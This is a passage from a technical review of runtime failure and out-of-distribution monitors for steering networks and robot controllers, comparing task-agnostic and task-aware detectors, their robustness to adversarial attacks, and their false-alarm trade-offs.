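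The researchers collected 349 simulated failures. About a third came from rain, snow, fog or darkness. The rest came from networks that were deliberately trained badly, for instance with wrong labels, and that drove in sunshine, as in training. These faulty networks are the closest thing to an attack in this group of studies, because the image is ordinary and only the prediction is wrong. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, ThirdEye predicted nearly all of these networks' failures up to three seconds ahead, and SelfOracle predicted 74%.

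ThirdEye also came out ahead in bad weather, but that result is doubtful. The study ranks detectors by the $F_3$ score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ and counts missed failures more heavily than false alarms:

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

For extreme weather, the paper reports that SelfOracle has a precision of 23%, a recall of 87% and an $F_3$ of 33%. But the formula for $F_3$ gives about 68% with that precision and recall, which is much closer to ThirdEye's 80%.

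Two years later the order in bad weather was reversed. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco tested both detectors again alongside deep ensembles. A deep ensemble consists of several steering networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and it raises an alarm when their angles disagree. These are the average $F_3$ scores, in per cent:

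| Cause of failure | SelfOracle | ThirdEye | Ensemble of 50 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather and darkness | 92 | 66 | 100 |
| Milder weather | 76 | 47 | 90 |
| Faulty network in sunshine | 57 | 84 | 93 |

Each detector used its own best threshold, which was stricter for SelfOracle than for ThirdEye, and this probably explains some of the change since 2022. The pattern in the table is still plausible, because bad weather changes the image and faulty training doesn't. The ensemble did best in every row, and a smaller one with five networks still averaged 90.

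SelfOracle predicted some failures of faulty networks even though they drove in familiar conditions, probably because a car that steers badly drifts out of position and its camera then shows the road from an unfamiliar angle. The timing supports this explanation. SelfOracle caught 82% of these failures one second before the car left the road, but only 41% three seconds before. Over the same interval, ThirdEye's rate fell only from 99% to 91%.

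A continuous attack on the steering would also push the car out of position, so a task-agnostic detector might pick up the effects of an attack that it couldn't detect in any single frame. But the warning would come late, perhaps too late at motorway speed.

*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a steering network's predictions are consistent when the camera image is altered. The monitor alters the image in a way that should have a known effect on the steering angle, then runs the network again. A slightly darker or noisier image should give the same angle, and a mirror image should give the opposite one. If the network outputs $s$ for the original and $s'$ for the mirror image, the score is $|-s-s'|$. For example, angles of 10 and −4 degrees give a score of 6.

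On a small robot vehicle driving around two circuits, the mirror test caught every failure of a faulty network, while four versions of SelfOracle each caught at most 12%. The results were much closer in a simulator. SelfOracle's VAE caught 79% of the failures of faulty networks, and the best altered-image test, which used higher contrast, caught 88%. The VAE caught all the failures caused by bad conditions, and the best altered-image test for these, which used mirror images, caught 54%. The false alarm rates were 17% for the VAE and 20% for each of the two altered-image tests, but these rates come from only ten normal recordings.

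The same VAE method caught only about 10% of failures in bad conditions on the robot. A detector's success in one environment with one way of setting the threshold therefore doesn't reliably predict its success with a different environment or threshold method.

The mirror test resembles feature squeezing, so it might work against attacks, although Ayerdi and colleagues didn't test it on any. FGSM fits its pattern to the network's weights pixel by pixel, and mirroring the image moves the pattern to pixels where it probably no longer fits. In the running example, the network might output 26 degrees for the attacked image and about 0 for its mirror image, for a score of 26. The test would fail for a network designed to treat left and right exactly alike, because its two angles would always be opposite, even under attack.

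### Which version of the claim holds up

The attack results below all come from scores that use only, or almost only, the image. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Score | Attack | Change per pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (Chen and colleagues) | FGSM on road images | Not stated | Scores largely overlapped with those of clean images |
| Reconstruction error and SVDD (Cai and Koutsoukos) | Lines painted on the road | Visible to anyone | Alarm in all 105 episodes |
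| Density (*PixelDefend*) | Four attacks on photographs | At most 0.03 | Density fell, more for FGSM than for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner |
| Variation in the quietest directions (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | FGSM on photographs | 0.04 | Perfect separation |
| Density from a model that also classifies (Fetaya and colleagues) | Carlini–Wagner on photographs | About 0.002 on average | Caught practically all |
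| The same density | Boundary attack on photographs | About 0.002 on average | Missed 67% to 72% |
| Detector trained on FGSM images (Gong and colleagues) | FGSM on photographs | 0.03 and 0.01 | Caught 99.97% and 0.3% |

The attacks in the table were not designed to evade the detector, including those it missed. The detector might also miss the attacks it caught if an attacker modified them to evade it.

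Detectors that ignore the task don't always miss attacks. Even reconstruction-based detectors can catch them, as Cai and Koutsoukos's VAE detector did with the painted lines. But an autoencoder scored by its average pixel error can miss perturbations much smaller than the errors it normally makes. The Yale experiment is the only one in the table that tests this directly on road images. The arithmetic of reconstruction error gives an independent reason to expect the same from other coarse autoencoders.

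A more accurate image generator would leave smaller reconstruction errors, so a small perturbation would stand out more, but it is uncertain whether this would make a dependable detector. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) studied detectors that use diffusion models to recognise AI-generated pictures. Their accuracy fell to nearly zero when PGD changed pixel values by up to 8 out of 255. Those attacks targeted the detectors themselves and the task was different, so the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on reconstruction, but weaker evidence about attacks on steering.

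The evidence better supports a different criticism of task-agnostic detectors, that they can't distinguish changes that matter from those that don't. Cai and Koutsoukos's detectors flagged the 36 episodes without a crash as well as the 69 with one, and PixelCNN gave low densities to noisy images that the ResNet mostly classified correctly. Both methods detected the attacks, but neither had information about how the changes affected the prediction.

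## Whether an attack on the network also defeats a detector that depends on it

A task-aware detector gets its information from the network under attack. The Yale detector, for example, uses a saliency map and activations that the steering network computes from the attacked image. A change to the image that makes the steering angle wrong could therefore also corrupt the information the detector needs to notice the error.

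### What happens to each signal

For a classifier, the most exposed signal is confidence, the probability of the top class. An attack that keeps raising the loss after the label has changed can end with the network almost certain of a wrong class. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, measured how much this matters for 16 detectors that use a finished classifier's features or outputs. Their attacks targeted only the classifier. These are the AUROCs of three of the detectors for telling attacked ImageNet photographs from clean ones, with a ResNet-50 as the classifier:

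| Score | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Distance to the nearest training features | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

An AUROC of 0.04 is much worse than guessing. It means that the network was more confident about a PGD image than about a clean one 96% of the time. Flagging unusually high confidence instead would raise the AUROC for PGD from 0.04 to 0.96, but it would lower the one for DeepFool from 0.61 to 0.39, and the detector would reject the clean images that the network is most confident about.

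Detection based on the network's features worked better, but not reliably. The Mahalanobis distance separated PGD images almost perfectly but was close to chance on the other two attacks. An attack can therefore change the features in a way that is easy to detect, but an engineer can't assume that the next attack will do the same.

Lorenz and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions behind a classifier's decision, to compare the saliency maps of each clean image and its attacked copy. The attacks often changed the map, though DeepFool changed it the least, so the map that the Yale detector uses may no longer show the real road after an attack.

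The estimated error has these problems too. The estimator is also a neural network itself, so small changes to its inputs may have large effects on its output. Chen and colleagues did not test their estimator against an adaptive attack.

### Two conditions at once

The usual reply is that the detector makes the attacker's job harder. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) formalises this by defining a successful attack as one that supplies inputs that make the classifier err and that the defence can't distinguish from ordinary ones. Its definition applies to a batch of inputs, which is easier to judge than the single frames a car has to process.

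How much harder the job becomes depends on how closely the detector's score is tied to the prediction. Suppose that the steering angle and the score both respond linearly to the pixels, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the two patterns of weights. It is 0 if the patterns are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For a given steering error, the smallest change that leaves the score where it was is longer than the smallest change overall by a factor of

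$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

With $c = 0$ the attacker can meet the second condition without a longer change. With $c = 0.5$ the change has to be 15% longer, and with $c = 0.9$ it has to be 2.3 times as long. With $c = 1$ no change meets both conditions.

This favours task-aware detection, because there is no particular reason to expect a score that ignores the steering network to resemble the network's weights. But a score that followed the steering angle would raise an alarm at every real bend. The score has to follow the steering error, so the detector needs an estimate of the correct angle that the attack hasn't corrupted.

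### Why a perfect error predictor is too much to ask

The Yale detector's target is $n(x) = |y - p(x)|$, where $p(x)$ is the predicted angle and $y$ the correct one. If a detector computed this exactly, there would be only two possibilities for the correct angle:

$$y = p(x) + n(x) \quad \text{or} \quad y = p(x) - n(x)$$

For the attacked road image, the network predicts 26 degrees and is off by 26 degrees, so the correct angle is either 0 or 52 degrees. The previous frame would usually settle which, since a car that was driving straight a twentieth of a second ago is unlikely to need a 52-degree turn. A perfect error predictor would therefore amount to a second steering network that the attack had not fooled, except that it would not give the direction of the error, and it would make more sense to use it for steering.

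Detecting an error takes less information than finding the correct answer. If a network predicts an angle of 26 degrees, an alarm that the error exceeds 5 degrees rules out only the angles between 21 and 31 degrees. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, an alarm rules out only the predicted class. An alarm reveals the correct class only when there are two classes.

In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for two-class problems without an attacker. A network that outputs a probability $p$ implies an estimate of its own squared error, $p(1-p)$. They showed that if a separate error predictor does better than this estimate, the network's probabilities must be systematically wrong on some inputs.

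When a network gives its answer a probability of 0.9, that implies an expected squared error of 0.09. If the answer is right only 70% of the time on roads with tar strips, the squared error there averages 0.25. An error predictor that detects this higher error also shows that the network could be improved by lowering the probability to 0.7 on those roads. In this sense, an error predictor's success is partly a sign that the network still has faults that can be corrected.

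The result doesn't carry over directly to steering, since a network that outputs only an angle gives no estimate of its own error. One observation from the same work still applies. A powerful enough error predictor could recompute the network's internal features from the input, so access to those features matters less as the predictor grows. The ten activations contain no information beyond what is in the photograph and the steering network's weights. Another source, such as a second sensor, can supply information that no amount of computing could recover from the photograph.

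### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Even a detector that only accepts or rejects inputs is hard to build if it must work against every attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls a classifier with a detector robust on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it accepts and correctly classifies the clean image, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered copy within $\epsilon$. He proved that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that correctly classifies every altered copy within $\epsilon/2$ without rejecting any.

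The construction has two steps:

1. Run the detector on the image. If there is no alarm, use the prediction.
2. If there is an alarm, search the images within $\epsilon/2$ of this one for any that raises no alarm, and use the prediction for that one.

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and the attacker has changed each pixel by at most 0.01. The clean original is then within the search range and raises no alarm, so the search must find an image that the detector accepts. That image may not be the original, but it is at most 0.01 from the attacked image and so at most 0.02 from the original. Within that distance, the detector accepts only images with correct predictions. The same argument works for steering if "correct" means within 5 degrees.

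Nobody knows an efficient way to search all those images when the detector is a neural network, so the theorem doesn't provide a classifier that could run in a car. Tramèr argues that even a slow robust classifier would be remarkable, because a shortage of computing doesn't seem to be what holds robust classifiers back. As evidence, though not proof, he notes that existing training methods already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but fall short on new ones. This suggests a shortage of data, and his construction needs no extra data.

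The theorem also shows that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$. Ignoring computing time, detection is therefore easier than classification only by a factor of two in the size of the attack. This result doesn't depend on what information the detector uses, so it applies equally to task-aware and task-agnostic detectors.

### What this implies for reported detection rates

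The theorem gives a quick check on published results. A classifier with a detector has a robust accuracy of at least

$$1 - (\text{false alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{classifier's error rate})$$

provided that the miss rate holds for every attack up to size $\epsilon$. Take Gong and colleagues' detector, whose false alarm and miss rates for FGSM on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.03$ add up to only 0.07%. Attached to a classifier that is right 90% of the time, it would have a robust accuracy of 89.9%. That implies an equally accurate classifier against changes of 0.015, or about 4/255, where the best result in 2021 was about 79%. The miss rate clearly doesn't hold for every attack, since the same detector missed almost all weaker FGSM images.

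Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported rates implied a classifier far better than any that existed. For example, the rates for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis score implied 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of 10/255, where the best classifier reached 59%. The rates in Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper, which introduced the score for low-variance pixel directions, implied 76% accuracy on ImageNet at 5/255, where the best classifier reached 30%.

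Researchers had tested most of the 14 detectors only against fixed attacks, chosen without regard to the detector. Many published detectors, both task-aware and task-agnostic, have failed when researchers tried adaptive attacks.

The results for detectors with a mathematical guarantee, which keeps their robust accuracy from being overstated, closely match the theorem. One such detector had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 37% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, and a classifier with the same kind of guarantee had 39% at 4/255.

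### A guarantee that uses the network's own output

Such guarantees show that a detector can depend on the attacked network and still withstand an attacker who knows all about it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the margin, the gap between a classifier's highest class score and the next highest. Suppose that the list of class scores can't move by more than $L$ times the distance the image moves. If a change of length at most $\epsilon$ has flipped the label, the altered image can't be far past the decision boundary, and its margin $q(\hat{x})$ satisfies

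$$q(\hat{x}) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon - q(x)$$

where $q(x)$ is the margin of the clean image. The detector doesn't have the clean image, but $q(x)$ is never negative, so it could simply reject everything with a margin of at most $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$. With $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the cut-off is 0.71. This catches every successful attack within the limit, however the attacker found it.

This also causes false alarms on clean images that lie near a boundary. For ordinary networks, the provable values of $L$ are too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate $L$ separately around each input, which reduces false alarms but weakens the guarantee. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attacked image in the tests, and the guarantee covered 62% to 82% of those images.

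With attacks limited to $\epsilon = 0.5$, about 2.3 grey levels per colour value if the change is spread evenly, one of these detectors also rejected 93.6% of clean images. Training the classifier on attacked images lowered the false alarm rate to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the detector caught every attack in the test with 3.6% false alarms, but those attacks were limited to $\epsilon = 0.1$, which is less than a tenth of a grey level per value at the usual 224×224 pixels.

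We would expect these figures from Tramèr's theorem, because a rejected clean image counts as a failure in the theorem. A detector that rejects 93.6% of clean images therefore implies a robust accuracy of at most 6.4%, which would not be a breakthrough.

A steering network has no obvious counterpart to the margin. In a classifier, an attacked image has to lie close to a boundary between classes, but a steering network's output of 26 degrees is as normal as any other.

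### Detectors that ignore the network can be attacked too

A task-agnostic detector doesn't share the steering network's faults, but it has its own. In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) tested eight attacks on seven novelty detectors, using five datasets. All seven detectors were types of autoencoder that learned from one familiar class and used only the image. The attacks tried to make familiar images look novel and novel ones look familiar.

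On handwritten digits, a plain autoencoder's average AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.051 under PGD, and the other six detectors fell to between 0.056 and 0.295. When the attacker had no access to the autoencoder and used a substitute, the autoencoder's AUROC was still 0.790, so keeping the detector secret helped a lot on this dataset. It helped much less on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC fell to 0.227. The AUROC there was only 0.550 before the attack, hardly better than guessing.

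Lo and colleagues also proposed a defence that restricts the autoencoder's code to a few patterns learned from the familiar class and trains the autoencoder on attacked images. It raised the AUROC under PGD to 0.706 on digits but only to 0.246 on CIFAR-10. Two of the eight attacks were designed specifically against this defence but did no better than plain PGD.

These experiments show that an attacker can reverse a detector's judgment of whether an input is novel, but none included a network for the detector to protect. They therefore leave open whether one small change to an input can fool both a steering network and a separate autoencoder. A small attack on the steering network may evade the autoencoder without extra effort, because it hardly raises the reconstruction error. An attacker who can make ordinary roads look novel can also keep a car in its cautious mode without attacking the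 steering network.

Detectors that use a classifier's output or features are also fragile when an attacker targets them. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, altered foreign images by up to 8/255 so that detectors on a CIFAR-10 network would score them as familiar. The AUROC of top-class probability fell to 0.038. GEN, which scores how spread out the class probabilities are, fell to 0.035, and a score based on the distance from the features to the decision boundaries fell to 0.179. The datasets and attack sizes differ too much from those of Lo and colleagues to show which kind of detector is weaker, but detectors can be easy to attack whether or not they use the network.

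Stoica and colleagues avoid part of the damage by adding random noise to 25 copies of each image, taking the median score, and giving a bonus to confident images whose scores barely vary across the copies. This raised GEN's AUROC under the same attack from 0.035 to 0.543, about the level of guessing. More noise protects better but makes familiar and foreign images harder to tell apart. Without any attack, this version reached 0.847, while a version with a quarter of the noise reached 0.912 but only 0.189 under attack.

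### Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

Results against fixed attacks are weak evidence of how robust any of these detectors is. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, point out that tests of several earlier defences attacked the classifier and not the detector, or used very small changes. For example, *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* reported large gains from training on attacked versions of both familiar and foreign images, but its CIFAR-10 tests used changes of 1/255. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detectors themselves at 8/255, almost all the earlier methods did worse than guessing. The near-perfect Mahalanobis result against PGD comes from the weaker kind of test.

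Making the classifier robust isn't enough to protect the detector. *HALO* (2025) argues from a small two-dimensional example that the detector also needs training on attacked foreign inputs. *RODEO* (2025), which trains a detector on attacked images, reports an average of 83.7% for novelty detection on clean images and 63.5% under attack, which is well above guessing but far too low for use in a car.

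How researchers summarise results across attacks also matters. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) averages its results over five attacks and one condition without an attack, but an attacker would choose whichever of the six the detector handles worst.

Lorenz and colleagues put adaptive attacks at the top of a four-level scheme for testing detectors, but they don't think surviving them should be the ultimate goal of OOD detection. That seems right for a monitor meant to notice snow, but not for a detector that is claimed to catch adversarial inputs, because an attacker can respond to the detector.

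An adaptive attack on the steering network succeeds if the angle is off by more than the tolerance, say 5 degrees, and the detector raises no alarm. An evaluation should report the share of frames on which this happens for a given size of change, along with the false alarm rate on clean frames. A low success rate may only mean that the attack was weak. Tramèr cites a detector for handwritten digits that reportedly missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks. The permitted change was larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could simply have replaced a 3 with a real 8.

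## False alarms on harmless novelty, and using both kinds of detector together

A detector that catches attacks may still be of little use if it raises too many false alarms. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two problems with such alarms: machines shut down unnecessarily, and operators learn to ignore the warnings. Both kinds of detector can react to harmless changes, though task-agnostic detectors seem bound to do so more often because their scores don't depend on whether a change affects the prediction.

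### Waiting until the robot does worse

One way to ignore harmless changes is to measure whether the robot has become worse at its job. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that does this without scoring images. The researchers first train a controller on sample environments and compute an upper bound on its average penalty in environments of the same kind. The penalty lies between 0 and 1, and for a robot arm it is 1 if a grasp fails and 0 if it succeeds. The bound is the average training penalty plus an allowance for the limited sample. For an arm trained on 500 simulated mugs, the bound was 0.1 with 99% confidence, or at most one failure in ten on average.

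The robot then works in $n$ new environments. Let $C'$ be its average cost there and $\overline{C}$ the bound. If the new environments are no harder than the old ones, an average far above the bound is improbable, and the p-value satisfies

$$p \le e^{-2n\tau^2}, \qquad \tau = \max(C' - \overline{C},\, 0)$$

The detector raises an alarm when the right-hand side is 0.05 or less. A single failed grasp gives $\tau = 0.9$ and a value of 0.20, so one trial can never trigger an alarm. Two failures in two trials give 0.04 and do trigger one. Four failures in ten trials give 0.17, so the detector stays silent even though the arm is failing four times as often as the bound allows.

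When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector needed four trials in simulation and three on a real arm to flag the change. In one simulated test with an obstacle-avoiding drone, they rearranged the obstacles in a way that barely affected the drone's performance. Their detector flagged 0.1% of the ten-environment test sets. Two standard detectors that use the network's output, one of which uses the top-class probability, flagged 100% and 98.6%.

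Those two detectors are task-aware, so using the network's output isn't enough to prevent needless alarms. Part of the gap may come from their thresholds, since they also raised too many alarms in new environments from the training distribution. But an alarm on nearly every set is still a poor result, because the drone's cost had hardly changed.

Measuring performance can also reveal problems that don't appear in the depth images the controller uses. For example, wind from a fan, at about 5 metres per second, made the real drone fly worse, and the detector flagged the decline.

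The robot has to perform badly often enough for the detector to reach the required confidence. In ten real flights through narrower gaps, its confidence reached only 81%, short of the 95% it needed. In simulation, the two standard detectors picked up small drops in performance better. For a steering network, the detector could measure performance by the car's distance from the centre of the lane, so the car would not have to crash. The method still can't judge a single image, such as the attacked road frame. But an attacker who alters the camera image can't hide the car's poor driving from a separate sensor that measures it.

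Some later methods try to warn of a failure before it happens. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained a network to predict from a drone's depth images whether the current flight would end in a collision. In 30 real flights, it missed no collisions and needlessly stopped 3 of 19 safe flights. The method guarantees limits on both kinds of error, but it needs examples of failures, and the guarantee covers only environments from the training distribution, which excludes an attacker's images.

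The same work shows why an engineer has to weigh misses and false alarms separately. In a simple example where 12.5% of runs fail, the predictor that makes the fewest mistakes overall never raises an alarm.

Other monitors look for harmful changes in a stream of inputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks a model's average error over time and limits the chance of a false alarm. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) checks, without needing correct answers, how strongly alternative versions of the model disagree with it on a batch of inputs. A single attacked frame would probably have little effect on either monitor.

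### Counting only changes that affect the prediction

A score for single images can also discount harmless changes. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, combine a density model, which is task-agnostic, with the gradient of the deployed network:

$$T(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla \log p(x) + \Delta f(x)$$

Here $T(x)$ is the novelty score, $f$ is the network's output and $p$ is the density of the training images. The gradient $\nabla f$ gives the pixel changes that affect the output most, and $\nabla \log p$ gives the changes that would make the image more typical. Their product is large when the image is unusual in a way the network is sensitive to. The term $\Delta f$ measures the curvature of $f$ and makes the score average zero on the training distribution.

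The linear steering model with 9,600 weights has zero curvature, so if the images are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the score is $-w^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$, where $w$ is the list of weights. In the earlier example with 1,000 quiet directions, this score amounts to the task-aware measurement that the FGSM step moved by about 16 natural standard deviations. A perturbation of the same size with random signs typically moves it by only half a standard deviation. The task-agnostic score $S$ does not distinguish the two perturbations.

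A real detector would be less precise because it must estimate $\nabla \log p$ with an imperfect generative model. Another limitation is that the score measures sensitivity rather than error. If road images varied equally in every direction, the linear model's score would be proportional to the difference between the steering angle and its average, so it would flag sharp bends that the network handled correctly.

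In a small two-dimensional test, Kozyra and Reinert shifted the data in different directions. Their score and the prediction error were both largest when the data shifted in the direction the model was most sensitive to, while a density score hardly changed with direction. On images, they report results competitive with established detectors, but the advantage depends on the type of shift.

### Two kinds of monitor on the same runway images

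Dario and colleagues compared the drawbacks of an input-only monitor and a model-based one for a network that finds the runway in simulated landing images. The 2,212 test images showed 79 runways that the network had not trained on. They counted a prediction as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely enough.

They used three measures, each a share of all images. The safety gain is the share the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. The residual hazard is the share the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts. The availability cost is the share the network gets right and the monitor rejects.

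The input-only monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are), and rejected images with extreme values compared with the training set. The model-based monitor used the same box method as Outside-the-Box, fitted to the features of correct detections in training. A third monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it was on a normal approach. The combinations below rejected an image if any one of their monitors raised an alarm.

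| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Aircraft position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Input-only | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Model-based | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Input-only and model-based | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

On these normal images, the input-only and model-based monitors stopped almost the same share of errors, but the input-only one rejected more than twice as many correct predictions. It rejected 19.1% of the images, and its safety gain was hardly better than the gain of about 0.039 expected from rejecting that many at random. The model-based monitor rejected 10.6%, and its safety gain was nearly twice the gain of about 0.021 expected from random rejection.

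The two mostly caught different errors, since their combined safety gain was close to the sum of their separate gains. Together they also rejected nearly as many correct predictions as the sum of what each rejected alone. Using all three monitors roughly halved the errors but rejected 41% of the images, three-quarters of which the network had classified correctly.

The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of them. The input-only monitor achieved a safety gain of 0.816 by rejecting every image, while the model-based monitor achieved only 0.047. The input-only monitor also rejected nearly every image under the lightest noise, where the network was still right 68% of the time.

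The model-based monitor did worse than chance under the heaviest noise, rejecting 46% of the correct predictions and only 6% of the wrong ones. This is probably because it works on the features of detected runways, so it has nothing to check when noise prevents the network from detecting one.

Dario and colleagues accept the input-only monitor's many rejections because the corruptions that trigger them are rare. That is reasonable for heavy sensor noise but less so for fog. At the middle fog level, the monitor rejected 79% of the images that the network handled correctly. The researchers also concede that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

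The input-only monitor used four simple statistics, so its results are weak evidence about autoencoders or density models. The experiment also included no adversarial inputs, although Dario and colleagues assign the detection of those to model-based monitors. An attack that made the runway disappear from the network's output might leave the model-based monitor tested here with nothing to check, as noise probably did.

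False alarms can also become more common after deployment. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a robot monitor that reads the controller's activations and keeps adjusting its threshold using only successful runs. It flagged 8% to 9% of successful runs in most simulated tests, but 19% to 37% when the conditions drifted in a compound way and failures became frequent. Adjusting the threshold on failed runs as well gave worse results. In one set of tests, false alarms fell from 8.2% to 0.5%, but the share of failures caught fell from 94% to 29%.

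### Requiring both alarms or either one

The runway monitors reject an image if any of them raises an alarm. The alternative is to require detectors to agree, so that a harmless novelty that sets off only one of them doesn't cause an interruption. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a monitor called FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are novel and its controller's choice of action is uncertain.

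FIPER measures novelty with two small networks that read the controller's image features. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on successful runs. Their outputs tend to differ on unfamiliar features, and the size of the difference is the novelty score. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many action sequences from the controller and computes their entropy. The entropy stays low if the samples fall into a few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and rises if they are scattered. FIPER adds up each score over recent steps and sets its thresholds using 10 or 50 successful runs, depending on the task.

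Römer and colleagues tested it on five tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel shape. They provoked failures with changes such as different block sizes. These are the averages for two ways of setting the thresholds:

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Changes during the run | 91% | 35% |
| Either signal | Changes during the run | 100% | 95% |
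| Both signals | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Either signal | Constant | 93% | 57% |

With the changing threshold, the either-signal rule flags nearly every run, which makes it almost useless. Comparing the first row with the last is fairer because their catch rates are about equal. Requiring both signals still produces far fewer false alarms, 35% against 57%. But 35% is high, and FIPER's mathematical limit on false alarms doesn't apply to the changing threshold used to get that result.

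Requiring both detectors to agree doesn't always work best. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combined a network that recognises failure in the current image with one that predicts the risk of the robot's next actions. The combined detector was tested on 150 runs of a robot controller called OpenVLA, half of them failures. Raising an alarm when either network gave a signal caught 62 failures with 21 false alarms, while requiring both signals caught 41 with 6. Accepting either signal also did better in all four simulated settings on a measure that rewards early alarms and penalises false ones. Some failures began while the image still looked normal, so only the prediction about the next actions could give a warning.

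The results differ partly because the signals differ. Liu and colleagues trained their signals on both failed and successful runs, and each signal was selective enough that accepting an alarm from either one added few false alarms. FIPER was trained only on successful runs, and its signals flagged many runs that went well. Accepting an alarm from either signal is practical when each signal rarely raises a false alarm.

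The better rule also depends on how often runs fail. At the rates measured for OpenVLA, raising an alarm when either signal flags a run, rather than only when both do, catches an extra 28% of failures but also flags an extra 20% of successful runs. That is worthwhile if half of all runs fail, but if one run in 1,000 fails, it adds about 700 false alarms for each extra failure caught. Römer and colleagues recommend the either-signal rule where failures could endanger people or damage expensive equipment.

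None of these tests included attacks, but the effect of requiring agreement on an attack that leaves the image ordinary is easy to work out. The combined detector can't catch more than its weaker half:

$$P(\text{both alarms}) \le \min\{P(\text{first alarm}),\, P(\text{second alarm})\}$$

Suppose a task-aware detector catches 90% of such attacks, while a coarse autoencoder flags 1% of them, no more than its rate on clean images. Requiring both alarms then catches at most 1% of the attacks, while accepting either catches at least 90%. If each detector has a false alarm rate of 1%, accepting either alarm gives a combined false alarm rate of at most 2%. Requiring both alarms also means an attacker has to fool only one detector.

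FIPER might miss fewer attacks than this, because its novelty score uses the controller's features, which an attack may disturb. But an attack that made the controller confidently choose the wrong action would keep the entropy low and prevent the alarm.

An engineer can also choose a different response for each type of alarm. A car could slow down in response to novelty alone, as Richter and Roy's robot did, and hand control to a person when the estimated steering error is high. Needless alarms from the novelty detector would then slow the car but wouldn't keep interrupting the driver.

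### When a clock beats the monitor

The figures for FIPER may also overstate how well it detects failure. In many robot tests, a run stops as soon as the robot succeeds, but a failing run continues until time runs out, so an alarm late in a run is nearly always correct, whatever caused it.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, tested this by replacing the monitor with a clock that counts steps and uses no sensor. They set its threshold with FIPER's own procedure and compared balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. On PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER 0.712.

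The lengths of the runs alone determine the best balanced accuracy that a clock could reach:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + D\right), \qquad D = \max_t \left[F_S(t) - F_F(t)\right]$$

Here $F_S(t)$ and $F_F(t)$ are the shares of successful and failed runs that have ended by step $t$. If 90% of the successes and none of the failures have ended by step 30, a clock that raises its alarm just after step 30 scores 0.95. This limit was at least 0.76 in 21 of 25 published sets of robot runs. In a new experiment with 816 runs, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's score from 0.500, the score expected from guessing, to 0.965.

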